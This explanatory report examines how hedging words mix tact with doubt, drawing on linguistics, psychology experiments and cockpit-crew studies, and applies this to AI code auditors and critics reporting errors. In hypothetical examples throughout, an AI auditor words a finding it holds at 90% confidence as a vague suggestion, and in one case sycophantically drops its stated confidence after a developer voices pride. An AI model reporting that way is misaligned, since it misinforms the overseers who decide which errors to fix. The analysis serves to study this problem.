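# Separating politeness hedges from epistemic hedges in AI critiques and error reports

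## Hedging words and the two jobs they do

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "might", "possibly" or "I think". People hedge when they are unsure, but also when they are quite sure and have something unwelcome to say. Because the same words serve both purposes, a reader often cannot tell doubt from tact. This ambiguity now matters in practice because AI systems search people's work for errors and report what they find in ordinary prose. In this report, an AI critic is such a system, a finding is its claim that a particular error exists, and the overseer is the person or model that decides what to do about the finding.

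Suppose an AI code auditor is 90% confident that an attacker can bypass a login check. It writes, "You may want to double-check this condition."

The overseer cannot tell from that sentence that the auditor is 90% confident, whether it found a way past the check or merely thought the line looked odd, or whether a mistake there would expose one test account or every customer. Suppose the auditor uses the same sentence for findings it holds at 90% and at 15%, with four of the weak kind for every strong one. Even an overseer who knew that mixture, and knew that the auditor's confidence was accurate, could infer only the average (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30), so the login bypass would enter the queue as a finding with a 30% chance of being real.

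In *Hedges* (1973), the linguist George Lakoff described a sergeant who says "You might want to close that window, Private Snurg." Lakoff noted that the sergeant has not, strictly speaking, ordered the private to do anything, but essentially has. The private can tell this from the difference in rank, but an overseer reading "you may want to" in an audit report has no comparable clue.

### From fuzzy categories to softened speech

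Most of Lakoff's paper on hedges concerns categories. Lakoff defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and showed that they mark degrees of membership in a category. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is unquestionably a bird. Lakoff borrowed the mathematics from Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets, in which a person can be tall to degree 0.8. Zadeh proposed that "very" squares the degree, so the same person is very tall to degree 0.64, though Lakoff thought this formula too simple. Hedges of this kind change the content of a claim, regardless of the speaker's doubts or the hearer's feelings.

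A performative verb, such as "promise" or "advise", carries out the act it names. In *Hedged performatives*, Fraser (1975) studied sentences that put a modal verb before a performative one, such as "I must advise you to remain quiet". The modal weakens the act, as "should" weakens the apology in Petcova's (2025) example, "I should apologize for running over your cat".

Later writers extended the term to cover a speaker's commitment to a whole statement, which is the sense that matters for error reports. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, defines a hedge as marking either a lack of commitment to the truth of a claim or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The auditor's hedge in the login case is of the second kind, since the auditor is almost fully committed to the claim and only the wording is weak.

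### Face, courtesy and blame

The standard explanation for why people express firm beliefs weakly comes from *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987), which bases its theory on face, the public self-image that people try to protect for themselves and for one another. *Understandings of Politeness* (Haugh and Kadar, 2013) summarises face as the desire to be approved of, which Brown and Levinson call positive face, and the desire to be free from interference, which they call negative face. A face-threatening act is an utterance that goes against either desire. Criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face. An error report usually threatens both, since it finds fault with someone's work and gives that person more work to do.

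The theory describes several ways of handling the threat, which the login finding can illustrate. The auditor could criticize bluntly, as in "This check lets attackers in." It could surround the criticism with approval and solidarity, as in "Lovely clean module, let's just tighten this line." It could avoid imposing by saying "you may want to," and this is the strategy where Brown and Levinson mainly place hedging. Or it could hint, as in "I wonder what happens here when the token is empty." According to Varttala's *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse* (2001), a speaker's choice depends on the hearer's relative power, the social distance between the two and how large an imposition the act is in their culture, none of which is the probability that the criticism is correct.

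A speaker uses an epistemic hedge because they are unsure that a claim is true, and a politeness hedge to spare the hearer's feelings or standing, however confident they are in the claim. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, gives "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" as an example of a politeness hedge. In *Communicating likelihood and managing face*, Bonnefon argues that softening a criticism is a separate function of "possibly" and "probably", and warns that readers can make errors of judgment when they mistake this softening for a report of likelihood.

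Speakers also hedge to protect themselves. Hyland observes that academic writers gain their reputations by making strong claims and lose them by overstating, so they distance themselves from their claims with phrases like "it seems that" or "the model implies". Viadrina's *Hedging*, an overview of the linguistic literature, points out that if a claim proves wrong, they can reply that they only offered it tentatively. This kind of hedge carries some information about confidence, because a doubtful claim needs more protection than a safe one. But how strongly people hedge also depends on how much a mistake would hurt them. An auditor that is 90% sure will still raise a false alarm one time in ten. If it is blamed heavily for false alarms, it has reason to write "may", which the overseer then mistakes for doubt about the bug.

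All these labels describe what wording does in a report, so we can apply them to a language model without assuming that the model is embarrassed or kind.

### Three tests, and where they fail

One way to identify a politeness hedge is to test whether it disappears when the code's author won't read the report. An AI auditor can review the same code twice. In the first run, it is told that the developer who wrote the login check will read the report. In the second, it is told that the developer has left the company and only the security team will see it. If "you may want to double-check this condition" in the first run becomes "this condition is wrong" in the second, courtesy probably explains the softer version.

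A hedge that remains when the author is no longer among the readers is harder to interpret. It may report doubt, but it may also be a habit, or a way for the auditor to avoid blame from the security team for a false alarm. Hyland counted hedges in 56 research articles from eight disciplines and found 14.6 per thousand words, with 18.5 in philosophy and 9.6 in physics. Such differences reflect the customs of a field as well as the state of its evidence, and a model that has absorbed those customs could keep hedging when it benefits nobody. The test can also miss real uncertainty, since the hedges that marked it may disappear along with the ones that marked deference when the audience changes. Hyland found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in textbooks from the same disciplines, and attributes the gap partly to readers, because a textbook author mostly sets out accepted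 claims and has no expert audience to persuade.

A report's stated confidence is how likely a reader should think the finding is, judging by the report's wording. The critic's elicited confidence is the probability it gives when asked separately, which looks like a more direct measure. If the critic writes "possibly" and then answers "90%", it was not using the hedge to express doubt.

But "possibly" has no agreed value to compare with the elicited probability. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Answers of 30% and 80% are therefore both consistent with the word. The comparison exposes only extreme mismatches, and the login finding, at 90%, is just outside the reported range. Conventions also affect how people state numbers. People often round them, and a round number can signal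 that the speaker is committing to less.

The number may also be wrong. Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. A critic is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(the error is real | confidence = *p*) = *p*,

so that out of a hundred findings it holds at 90%, about ninety turn out to be real errors. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial language models in 2025 and found calibration errors as large as 44%. When words and number disagree, then, the overseer learns that something other than the elicited probability shaped the words, but does not yet learn which of the two to act on.

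The remaining test is grammatical and depends on what the hedge qualifies. "This check possibly lets attackers in" weakens the claim. "Could I point out that this check lets attackers in?" leaves the claim at full strength and weakens the act of criticising, much as Fraser's modals do. An overseer could tell doubt from tact by parsing the sentence if speakers hedged the claim only out of doubt and the act of criticising only out of tact.

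A hedge's grammatical position does not reliably show whether it expresses politeness or doubt. In "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", the hedge is on the claim, yet the speaker may have no doubt about it. Varttala raises the same objection to a related scheme that Prince, Frader and Bosk drew from conversations between physicians. They separated hedges on the content ("his feet were sort of blue") from hedges on the speaker's commitment ("I think his feet were blue"). Varttala accepts the distinction in theory but finds it hard to uphold in real text, because one speaker can blur the content for the same social reasons that lead another to add "I think". The grammatical test fails even more clearly on the auditor's sentence, where "may" applies to what the reader wants and there is no claim about the login check to qualify.

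All three failures arise because one hedge can do several jobs at once. Wellner (2023), in *Towards a taxonomy of hedging devices in Standard German*, gives the example "He is kind of rich, I guess." The man may be borderline rich, the speaker may not know his finances, or the speaker may know he is rich but be talking to someone poor. Wellner concludes that an outsider cannot be certain of the motive, and Hyland reaches much the same view of academic prose. A program that counts "might" and "possibly" therefore measures how much a critic hedges, but not why. According to Viadrina's overview, no expression is inherently a hedge, so no complete list of hedges could exist.

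The tests are still worth running, especially together and on an AI system. Researchers can easily change one fact about the reader and ask a language model for the same review again with no memory of the first, which they can't do with a human reviewer. If the wording softens when the developer is present but the elicited confidence stays at 90%, courtesy is by far the most likely explanation, though self-protection could produce the same pattern if the developer is the person most likely to complain.

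### Four things in one report

Much of the trouble with "You may want to double-check this condition" is that one short phrase has to convey four things: whether the error exists, which is a fact about the code; how sure the critic is, which is a fact about the critic; severity, or how much harm the error would do if it is real; and how kindly the critic puts this to the person who wrote the code.

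Confidence, severity and tone vary independently. An auditor can be 99% sure of a misspelt label and 30% sure of a flaw that would expose ten thousand accounts. The second deserves attention first because its expected loss is three thousand accounts. The auditor can report either finding warmly or curtly. A version of the login report that separated the finding, confidence, severity and courtesy might read: "An attacker can log in by sending an empty token. I am about 90% confident of this. It would expose every customer account. The rest of the module was easy to follow." The overseer can act on this version, and it is hardly rude.

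Ulmer and colleagues report that people are more likely to hedge when the consequences are serious and when they address someone of higher status. An AI critic that had picked up both habits would use its weakest wording for serious errors in the work of high-status people.

How much this matters depends on who reads the critique. An AI reviewer comments on a draft, such as a scientific paper or a report, and often addresses its author, who could lose face. An AI debater argues before a judge against an answer that a person or another model gave. The judge is the overseer and has no face to lose over the answer, so a hedge that spares the opponent misinforms the judge. A code auditor's report may go to a security team or straight to the developer. In a small company the developer is quite likely to be the overseer too, so the hedge protects the feelings of the person who most needs to know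 the probability.

Politeness hedging also differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please a user at the expense of accuracy. The two can look alike, and both may stem from a wish to please, but only sycophancy changes the finding. An auditor that writes "you may want to double-check" but answers "90%" when asked for a probability has kept its finding and worded it vaguely. If the developer then mentions being proud of the login code, and the auditor answers "40%" when asked again, the finding has changed, and even a report that stated the new number clearly would mislead the overseer.

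## How people soften warnings and how listeners read them

Many people soften bad news, and an AI auditor does the same when it is 90% sure of a finding but words it as a suggestion. Psychologists have measured how much people change the probability they state to be kind or avoid blame, and whether listeners correct for this. Aviation researchers have studied the same habit in cockpits, where a misread warning can be fatal.

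### Passing on a 50% risk

Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 American adults to give a friend bad news in two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the friend has just bought a used car without a warranty, and the participant thinks it has a 50% chance of breaking down in the next few months. In the other, the friend has put all their savings into stocks, and the participant thinks the stocks have a 50% chance of losing their value. Participants chose their reply to the friend from seven phrases, ranging from "a very small probability" through "evenly probable" to "quite probable".

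Participants then gave a reason for their choice. They could say they wanted to communicate the probability they had in mind, to be tactful, or to be cautious in case they were wrong. Sirota and Juanchich class tact and caution as face-managing intentions, because tact protects the friend's face and caution protects the speaker's own. Of the 264 answers (two from each person), 136 gave informing as the reason, 110 (41.6%) gave a face-managing reason, and 18 gave some other reason.

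Pooling the two scenarios shows how each group conveyed the 50% risk:

| Speaker's stated reason | Answers | Understated the risk | Chose "evenly probable" | Overstated the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To inform | 136 | 13 (10%) | 76 (56%) | 47 (35%) |
| To be tactful | 69 | 27 (39%) | 20 (29%) | 22 (32%) |
| To be cautious | 41 | 18 (44%) | 8 (20%) | 15 (37%) |

Speakers who managed face by being tactful or cautious understated the risk about four times as often as informative speakers. Roughly a third of every group overstated it, so the main difference is that face-managing speakers understated the risk where informative speakers answered accurately.

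Averages hide most of this distortion. Sirota and Juanchich also asked participants what number each phrase meant to them, because one person's "rather probable" was 60% and another's was 80%. Informative speakers conveyed an average risk of 57.3%, tactful speakers 6.8 points less (50.5%) and cautious speakers 11.6 points less. The tactful average was almost exactly right, although fewer than a third of the tactful answers used the accurate phrase. An overseer who checked a thousand such reports against the facts might find no overall bias even though most of the individual reports were misleading.

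Caution can lead speakers to overstate a probability as well as understate it. In the car scenario, ten cautious speakers understated the risk and ten overstated it. A speaker has reason to play the danger down if they fear blame for a false alarm, and to play it up if they fear blame for a missed breakdown. Four people gave a "better safe than sorry" reason for exaggerating. By the same logic, an auditor's self-protective wording will depend on whether its developers penalise false alarms or missed bugs more heavily.

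Participants gave their reasons after choosing a phrase, so some may have picked a low one carelessly and called it tact afterwards. Sirota and Juanchich avoided this problem in an earlier experiment, in 2013, by instructing speakers to be informative, tactful or cautious. The tactful and cautious speakers chose lower probabilities. But such instructions may also hint at the answer the experimenter wants, which is why the later study let people choose their own intentions. Each experiment avoids the other's main weakness, so together they are good evidence that tact lowers the stated probability when people have to express themselves by choosing a probability phrase.

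### Why "possible" deafness sounds likelier than "possible" insomnia

A listener who knows that people soften bad news might correct for it. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, tested whether listeners do. They asked 810 French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so a listener who knew how common they were had no reason to think one more likely than the other.

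For each condition, participants rated how well 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% matched the probability the doctor had in mind. Bonnefon and Villejoubert took the highest-rated percentage, or peak, as the participant's reading of "possibly". They then asked participants whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or because he wanted to announce the news tactfully.

| | Average peak, if the listener heard doubt | Average peak, if the listener heard tact | Share who heard tact | Average peak, all listeners |
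|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 0.57 | 0.71 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
| Deafness | 0.55 | 0.74 | 60% | 0.67 |

Listeners took the same word from the same doctor to mean 59% for the mild condition and 67% for the serious one. Psychologists call this the severity bias. The table suggests that it comes from mixing two kinds of listener. If a share *t* of listeners hear tact, the average reading is

average = *t* × (peak for tact) + (1 − *t*) × (peak for doubt).

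For deafness, this gives 0.60 × 0.74 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.66, which differs from the reported 0.67 because of rounding. For insomnia, it gives 0.174 × 0.71 + 0.826 × 0.57 = 0.59, as reported.

The average of a group always equals the weighted average of its parts, so the match is not evidence for the theory. The evidence is that the share of listeners who heard tact more than tripled from insomnia to deafness, while the readings within each group stayed nearly the same, both for listeners who heard tact and for those who heard doubt. If we keep the insomnia peaks and raise only the share who heard tact to 60%, the average rises from 0.59 to 0.65, most of the way to the figure for deafness.

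An older explanation, which Weber and Hilton proposed in 1990, is that severe outcomes worry people and draw their attention to higher probabilities. If so, worry should affect everyone who dreads deafness, whether or not they think the doctor is being polite. But the 295 participants who believed the doctor was expressing doubt about both conditions had practically identical peaks, at 0.57 for insomnia and 0.56 for deafness. They also considered deafness the worse news, since Bonnefon and Villejoubert had excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was worse.

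The experiment provides weaker evidence about cause and effect. Bonnefon and Villejoubert did not assign listeners to interpret "possibly" as tact or as doubt, so a listener might have first decided that deafness was likely and then inferred that "possibly" was meant tactfully. Sirota and Juanchich point out that in later experiments, perceived intention and perceived probability were linked whichever question came first. This makes an effect of question order unlikely but doesn't fully rule out the reverse explanation.

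Medical news also differs from criticism, since a doctor who predicts deafness isn't finding fault with the patient's work. Bonnefon and Villejoubert's preliminary study from 2005 tested statements closer to error reports. It found that people took "possibly" and "probably" to mean higher probabilities in criticisms and impositions than in harmless statements.

### Two ways to get it wrong

These listeners were trying to undo a distortion that may or may not have been there, and they could go wrong in either direction.

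Suppose a doctor is unsure and uses "possibly" to mean 55%. A patient who expects tact takes it to mean about 74%, 19 points too high. Bonnefon and Villejoubert are mainly concerned with this error, because a patient who overestimates the risk of a side effect may refuse the right treatment. When they wrote, a European guideline recommended that medicine leaflets describe the likelihood of side effects in words.

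Now suppose the doctor is 90% sure but says "possibly" to be kind. A patient who takes the word at face value estimates the probability at about 55%, which is 35 points too low. A patient who recognises the kindness estimates about 74%, which is still too low because they know to revise upwards but not by how much.

No standard correction would work for both patients. Knowing how common tact is wouldn't settle the matter for a listener either, because neither use is rare enough to ignore. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count by Youmans in which 39% of probability terms in American English speech served to manage face rather than to communicate likelihood. Speakers and listeners also disagree about motives. The speakers in Sirota and Juanchich's experiment mostly said they meant to inform, whereas listeners in an earlier study believed that people giving bad news were mainly protecting themselves.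 Sirota and Juanchich warn that the results may differ because those listeners were judging experts. They also suggest that speakers may flatter themselves about their motives, or that listeners may be too cynical.

The severity bias would distort priorities in an audit queue. Suppose a code auditor uses "possibly" for two findings that it considers 55% likely, a misspelt label and a flaw that exposes every customer account. If overseers read the word as the French participants did, they might put the label at 59% and the account flaw at 67%. They would then weigh each probability by the harm at stake when deciding what to fix first, so severity would count twice. Whether people expect tact from a machine is a separate question.

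### Tact is harder to hear when the listener is busy

Working out that someone is being polite also takes effort. Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011) studied this in *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts* using the word "some", which people can use to be polite, just as they can use "possibly". "Some people hated your speech" is literally true even if everyone hated it, and a tactful friend might say it in that case.

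In one study, 356 psychology students imagined that they had given a speech at a small political rally or organised a group trip, and that someone who was there told them that some people had "loved" or "hated" it. The students then said whether it was possible that everybody had felt that way. Half of them had to remember a pattern of four dots while they answered.

Without the memory task, 55% of the students who heard "hated" thought it possible that everybody had hated it, while 27% of those who heard "loved" thought it possible that everybody had loved it. When students had to remember the dots, both figures were 44%. Students treated criticism and praise differently, as they should if people soften criticism, only when they had no second task.

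Response times fit the same pattern. In the "hated" version, without the memory task, students took an average of 13.9 seconds to conclude that everybody might have hated the speech and 10.2 seconds to conclude that not everybody had. The researchers are cautious about this result because the experiment used only two scenarios. Mazzarella and colleagues also question what such delays measure, since understanding a statement is different from accepting it. A student may see at once that everyone could have hated the speech and then need a few seconds to believe it. Either kind of delay makes an overseer with two hundred findings to review more likely to take the softened version literally.

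In *The risk of polite misunderstandings*, Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys (2011) warn that confusion about what a speaker means can be useful when little is at stake, because it lets both people avoid an awkward moment, but dangerous when a crew is flying an aircraft in an emergency or a patient is choosing a treatment. People are most likely to be polite about the most sensitive matters, so this confusion is most common in the situations where it does the most harm.

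One possible remedy is to help listeners recognise politeness. In conversation, the way a sentence begins may help. Bonnefon, Dahl and Holtgraves compared two such cues over eight experiments in *Some but not all dispreferred turn markers help to interpret scalar terms*. A long pause before a statement led listeners to expect bad news. Starting with "Well" was less effective, apparently because it only prompted listeners to think harder, without indicating which interpretation to favour. A written audit report has no pauses, so its reader has to rely on cues more like "Well".

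### Letters that apologise instead of hedging

The speakers in Sirota and Juanchich's experiment had to choose a probability phrase, so they could soften the news for their friend only by changing the probability they expressed. People who write freely have other ways to soften news, and they seem to use them.

Clelland and Haigh (2023), in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, asked 200 people with no experience as health professionals to imagine being medical specialists and write a letter giving a diagnosis. The diseases, such as multiple sclerosis, were life-altering and had no definitive test. Some participants wrote to the patient and others to the patient's family doctor, who has much less face to lose. The instructions also told them that they were either certain or uncertain of the diagnosis. This is close to running the audience test on people,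 since the reader changes while the facts stay the same.

Writing to the patient rather than the family doctor made people more apologetic, but they did not hedge significantly more. Letters to the patient averaged 1.24 phrases such as "unfortunately" or "I'm sorry", against 0.43 in letters to the doctor, and were about 101 words long instead of 80. The number of hedges depended on the writer's certainty, averaging 5.58 per letter for an uncertain diagnosis and 2.97 for a certain one.

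People seem to have found it hard to be honest about doubt and kind at the same time. When the diagnosis was uncertain, they took over nine minutes to write to the patient and seven to write to the doctor. Writing time did not differ significantly between the two readers when the diagnosis was certain.

Clelland and Haigh then gave each letter to a new participant and asked how likely the patient was to have the disease. Letters to patients and letters to doctors produced similar answers. The writers had protected the patient's face without changing the probability that readers inferred, and a good error report needs to do the same for its recipient.

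This is the strongest evidence that courtesy need not distort stated confidence, but it has limits. Letters to patients contained slightly more hedges, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.08). Clelland and Haigh planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. The writers were not writing to real patients and had time to revise. The readers were outsiders who knew whom each letter addressed and may have allowed for that, so a patient might read the same letter differently.

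A 2016 experiment by Holtgraves and Perdew, which Clelland and Haigh set out to extend, suggests that people also soften criticism by being indirect. Participants had to tell either a friend or someone else that the friend was failing at university because of drinking and partying. They rarely used explicit hedges with either listener, but they were more indirect with the friend, saying things like "Well I'd be failing too if I partied that often." The more indirect a message was, the less probable readers judged the drinking explanation to be, although their average judgments did not differ between messages to the friend and messages to someone else. Counting words like "might" and "possibly" would therefore miss much of what people do to soften criticism, some of which can still make a claim seem less probable to readers.

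A larger loss of information in the letters had little to do with tact. Readers put the probability of a diagnosis at only 70% when the writer was certain of it, compared with 63% when the writer was uncertain, even though the experimenters had made the difference as plain as possible to the writers. Writers who were certain still used about three hedges per letter, perhaps because they thought a specialist's letter should sound that way. Across all the letters, readers judged those with more hedges to be more polite and their diagnoses to be less probable.

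Clelland and Haigh suggest that people may use words like "possibly" mainly to express real doubt, and may show politeness in other ways. The earlier experiments don't contradict this, because they allowed different kinds of response. People who could apologise, explain or add a kind sentence mostly didn't change the probability they stated, while people who could choose only a probability phrase often chose a lower one. An auditor whose report has a separate place for courtesy may therefore have less reason to understate a probability to be polite.

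### Softened warnings in the cockpit

Listeners who misread a hedge in a laboratory study face no consequences. Aviation records contain real warnings, usually from a first officer, who is second in command, to a captain, who has the final say.

Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* recounts the Air Florida crash of January 1982. The aircraft had waited in freezing weather for 45 minutes since its de-icing, and a frozen indicator gave a false reading of engine power. The first officer commented on the ice several times and suggested checking it again. The captain answered that they would leave in a minute. During the takeoff roll, the first officer said of the engine readings, "That don't seem right, does it?" The captain replied that the readings were right. The first officer disagreed, then added "maybe it is", and finally said "I don't know." The aircraft crashed into the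 Potomac River.

Fischer treats the first officer's indirectness as a likely reason that the warnings failed, and also notes that listeners can mistake politeness for indecision. But the first officer may have been undecided by the end, since the captain insisted that a faulty instrument was right. We can't tell from the transcript which of the first officer's words expressed deference rather than doubt.

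In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (1986), Goguen, Linde and Murphy looked for patterns in the cockpit transcripts of eight accidents. They divided the talk into 1,725 utterances and rated each one for mitigation, meaning how much its wording softens it. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly mitigated. To check the scale, six airline professionals rated a sample and agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, which just met the researchers' standard.

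Crew members softened requests to superiors more than requests to subordinates. They softened requests less once the whole crew had recognised a problem or an emergency. This is only slightly reassuring, because a crew member who notices something the captain has missed is speaking before the whole crew has recognised it.

When someone raised a new topic, the others were less likely to take it up if the wording was softer. Among 62 suggestions that needed the captain's approval, those not adopted were softer on average than those adopted (*p* = 0.008). In 1988, Linde added transcripts of fourteen flight-simulator sessions and reported that softened topics and softened suggestions to the captain again failed more often than direct ones.

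Softening may well have caused the failures, but there are other possible explanations. A first officer who doubts their own suggestion will also word it more softly, and a captain may be right to reject a doubtful suggestion. A first officer may also soften a proposal because the captain already seems set against it. The researchers measured whether the captain took up each suggestion, but did not record whether the suggestion was correct. They acknowledge that accident transcripts cannot show directly how softening affects the chance of a crash. Crews with good safety records also use softened language, so its presence alone doesn't show that a cockpit is dangerous.

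### What pilots write and what they rate highly

Experiments with invented incidents avoid some of these problems, because every pilot responds to the same facts. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave eight incidents to 157 male pilots from three American airlines. In one, the other pilot is flying towards a thunderstorm 25 miles ahead. The pilots wrote down exactly what they would say to avoid it, with captains imagining that they were correcting a first officer and first officers a captain.

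Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly hinted, as in "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which points out the storm on the radar but leaves the captain to decide what to do. Both groups were more direct in high-risk incidents. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. Among first officers, commands, suggestions and statements of shared obligation together rose from 24% to 47%, but hints were still their most common choice.

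Politeness theory predicts that people will be more indirect about more embarrassing mistakes. Fischer and Orasanu found that first officers followed this pattern with captains only when the risk was high. In those cases, they hinted more at the more embarrassing errors, even though these errors most urgently needed a clear warning. When the risk was low, they were more direct about a captain's serious errors than about minor oversights.

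Rank appears to matter more than who the speaker is. Fischer and Orasanu repeated the task with 31 female American pilots and again found that captains gave commands while first officers hinted. Among 376 pilots from three European countries, the gap between the ranks was smaller, and in one group the first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

In a final study, another 63 pilots imagined that they had just made the mistake in each incident and rated how effective various corrections would be in getting them to act. Both captains and first officers rated commands below statements of shared obligation, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now," even when the risk was high. Captains also rated hints from first officers above commands from first officers, and pilots rated hints especially highly for embarrassing mistakes.

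Half of the pilots saw each correction with a reason, for instance that cells were showing on the radar. They rated these versions more effective than the bare ones and equally direct. A reason can make a request less of an imposition, because it shows that the turn is needed because of the storm and not because of the speaker's opinion of the other pilot. It also lets the other pilot check the problem for themselves. An auditor could be courteous in the same way, without weakening the claim, by writing, "We need to fix this check before release, because an empty token logs anyone in."

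The ratings don't show that such wording works better in flight. Fischer writes that the top score went to communications that were "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate", and the bottom score to those that were "tactless, excessive or inappropriate". The pilots were therefore partly rating tact, which was bound to lower the scores for commands. Nobody flew an aircraft, real or simulated, after receiving the corrections, so we don't know which would have led to a faster or safer response.

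The two kinds of evidence also conflict on hints. Captains rated hints highly, but captains in the accident transcripts were less likely to act on softened suggestions. One reason may be that the captains in the rating task had just read a description of their mistake, so they knew what each hint was about. A captain who has not noticed a storm has to work out both that there is a problem and that the first officer wants the plane to turn.

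A hint can also be free of hedging. Some first officers wrote things like "Clearance was to 9000!", which states the problem with complete confidence but leaves the request unspoken. The equivalent in an audit report would be "An empty token gets past this check", with no instruction to fix it. "I think we need to deviate" softens a clear request with "I think", and pilots rated that form above a command. These studies are more about softened requests than softened claims. They suggest that an overseer needs to know what the problem is and why it matters, and that a courteous phrase does little harm if both are clear.

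Goguen and colleagues suggested training junior crew to speak more directly, and testing in simulators whether that improves performance. Fischer and Orasanu proposed giving crews examples of wording that appeals to shared responsibility, since the pilots they studied valued it but seldom used it. Some airlines have introduced assertiveness training, but according to *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of the 2011 review, it was not yet clear whether the programmes worked.

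## Why language models soften criticism

Language models learn to write from human text, so they may pick up people's habit of softening bad news. Developers then train them on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better, and either step could soften the wording further. Psychologists have a mathematical model of how a polite speaker chooses words, which helps separate these causes by showing how much a speaker must value pleasing the listener before choosing a hedge over a plain statement.

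### A speaker with three goals

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, treat politeness as a choice among phrases. Bob recites a poem that Ann thinks deserves zero hearts out of three, and asks her how it was. She can say that it was "terrible", "good", "not terrible" and so on. Each phrase *w* has a utility:

U(*w*) = *a* × ln P(*s* | *w*) + *b* × E[V | *w*] + *c* × ln P(φ | *w*) − cost(*w*)

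The first term measures how well a phrase, *w*, informs Bob. P(*s* | *w*) is the probability he gives to the true state of affairs, *s*, after hearing it. The second term measures how much the phrase pleases him. V is the value he puts on each possible state, so E[V | *w*] is how good the news sounds to him, whether or not it is true. The third term covers self-presentation. Ann would like Bob to see a certain mix of honesty and kindness in her, written φ, and a phrase scores well if it leads him to infer that mix. Longer phrases have slightly lower utility. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each goal counts, and Ann is more likely to choose phrases with higher utility.

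The same formula can describe a code auditor that has found a bug and is certain of it. In this example, self-presentation has zero weight and there is no penalty for an extra word. Assume that "This is a bug" leaves the developer 95% sure of the bug, and "This might be a bug" only 55% sure. The developer values code without the bug at 1 and code with it at 0.

| Wording | Developer's belief in the bug | Informing: ln P(bug) | Pleasing: expected value |
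|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a bug" | 95% | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| "This might be a bug" | 55% | −0.60 | 0.45 |

The hedge loses ln(0.95/0.55) = 0.547 on informing and gains 0.40 on pleasing. It therefore has the higher utility when

*b* × 0.40 > *a* × 0.547, or *b*/*a* > 1.37.

An auditor that weighs pleasing and informing equally reports the bug plainly. If it weighs pleasing twice as heavily as informing, it hedges, because the hedge scores 0.30 and the plain report scores 0.05. Because the auditor is certain of the bug, this is purely a politeness hedge.

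The threshold drops as the news gets worse. If the bug is serious enough to be worth −1 to the developer, the hedge scores 0.80 higher on pleasing and has the higher total score once *b*/*a* passes 0.68. An auditor with fixed weights would therefore hedge about dangerous bugs while describing cosmetic ones plainly.

It doesn't help much either if the developer recognizes the hedge as politeness. The French participants who thought their doctor was being tactful took "possibly" deaf to mean about a 74% chance of deafness. If the developer reads "might" that way, they are less comforted but also less misled, and the threshold falls slightly, to 1.19.

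This assumes that kindness means pleasing someone as they read the report. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a speaker who thinks about the future may find it kind to be informative. If V measured how the developer feels next month, after ignoring a warning that said "might" and losing customer data, the plain report could score higher on both terms.

To test the full model, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 Americans twelve scenarios like the one about the poem. They asked participants to give accurate feedback, make the listener feel good, or do both, by choosing one of eight phrases. When the work was very bad and participants had to do both, they tended to choose phrases like "It wasn't terrible", which are vague enough to spare the listener but still rule out high praise. Only the version of the model with all three goals reproduced this preference. It explained the data at least 50,000 times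 better than the next-best version, which included only informing and self-presentation.

Self-presentation also received the largest weight under every instruction. For people told to be both accurate and kind, the fitted weights were 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for pleasing and 0.54 for self-presentation. These weights can't be used directly in the bug example, because the value of each state in that experiment ran from zero to three hearts. Much of the softening came from how speakers wanted to look, but that motive can also make criticism harsher. In the model, a speaker who wants to seem honest is harsher than one who is simply honest, because listeners won't mistake "It was terrible" for flattery. Training an AI critic to look rigorous might therefore make it overstate its findings.

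### Models that hedge their praise

Zhao and Hawkins (2025) gave language models the same kind of scenario in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. Their 208 scenarios combined thirteen settings, such as a concert or a presentation, with four levels of quality and four goal conditions (inform, be kind, do both, or no stated goal). In the first experiment, each model chose from the same eight phrases 30 times per scenario.

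Two large models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, chose much as people had, with rank correlations with human choices of 0.75 and 0.67. The correlation was only 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below 0.2 for the smallest models. When Llama 3.3 had to be both informative and kind about a worthless performance, it favoured "wasn't terrible", as people did.

The models matched people less closely when told only to inform. People then often said that a poor performance "was bad", while the models sometimes used softer phrases. Telling an AI critic to be accurate may therefore not be enough to remove its politeness. The models differed a lot when given no goal. Seven of the eleven made choices closest to those they made when told to be both informative and kind, but GPT-4o's were almost identical to those it made when told to inform, with a correlation of 0.99.

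In the second experiment, people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote feedback freely. Zhao and Hawkins then showed pairs of responses to 156 evaluators, who preferred the model's response to the human one in 66% of trials. They preferred the model's response most often when the goal was to inform (about 72% of the time) and least often when no goal was stated (about 58%).

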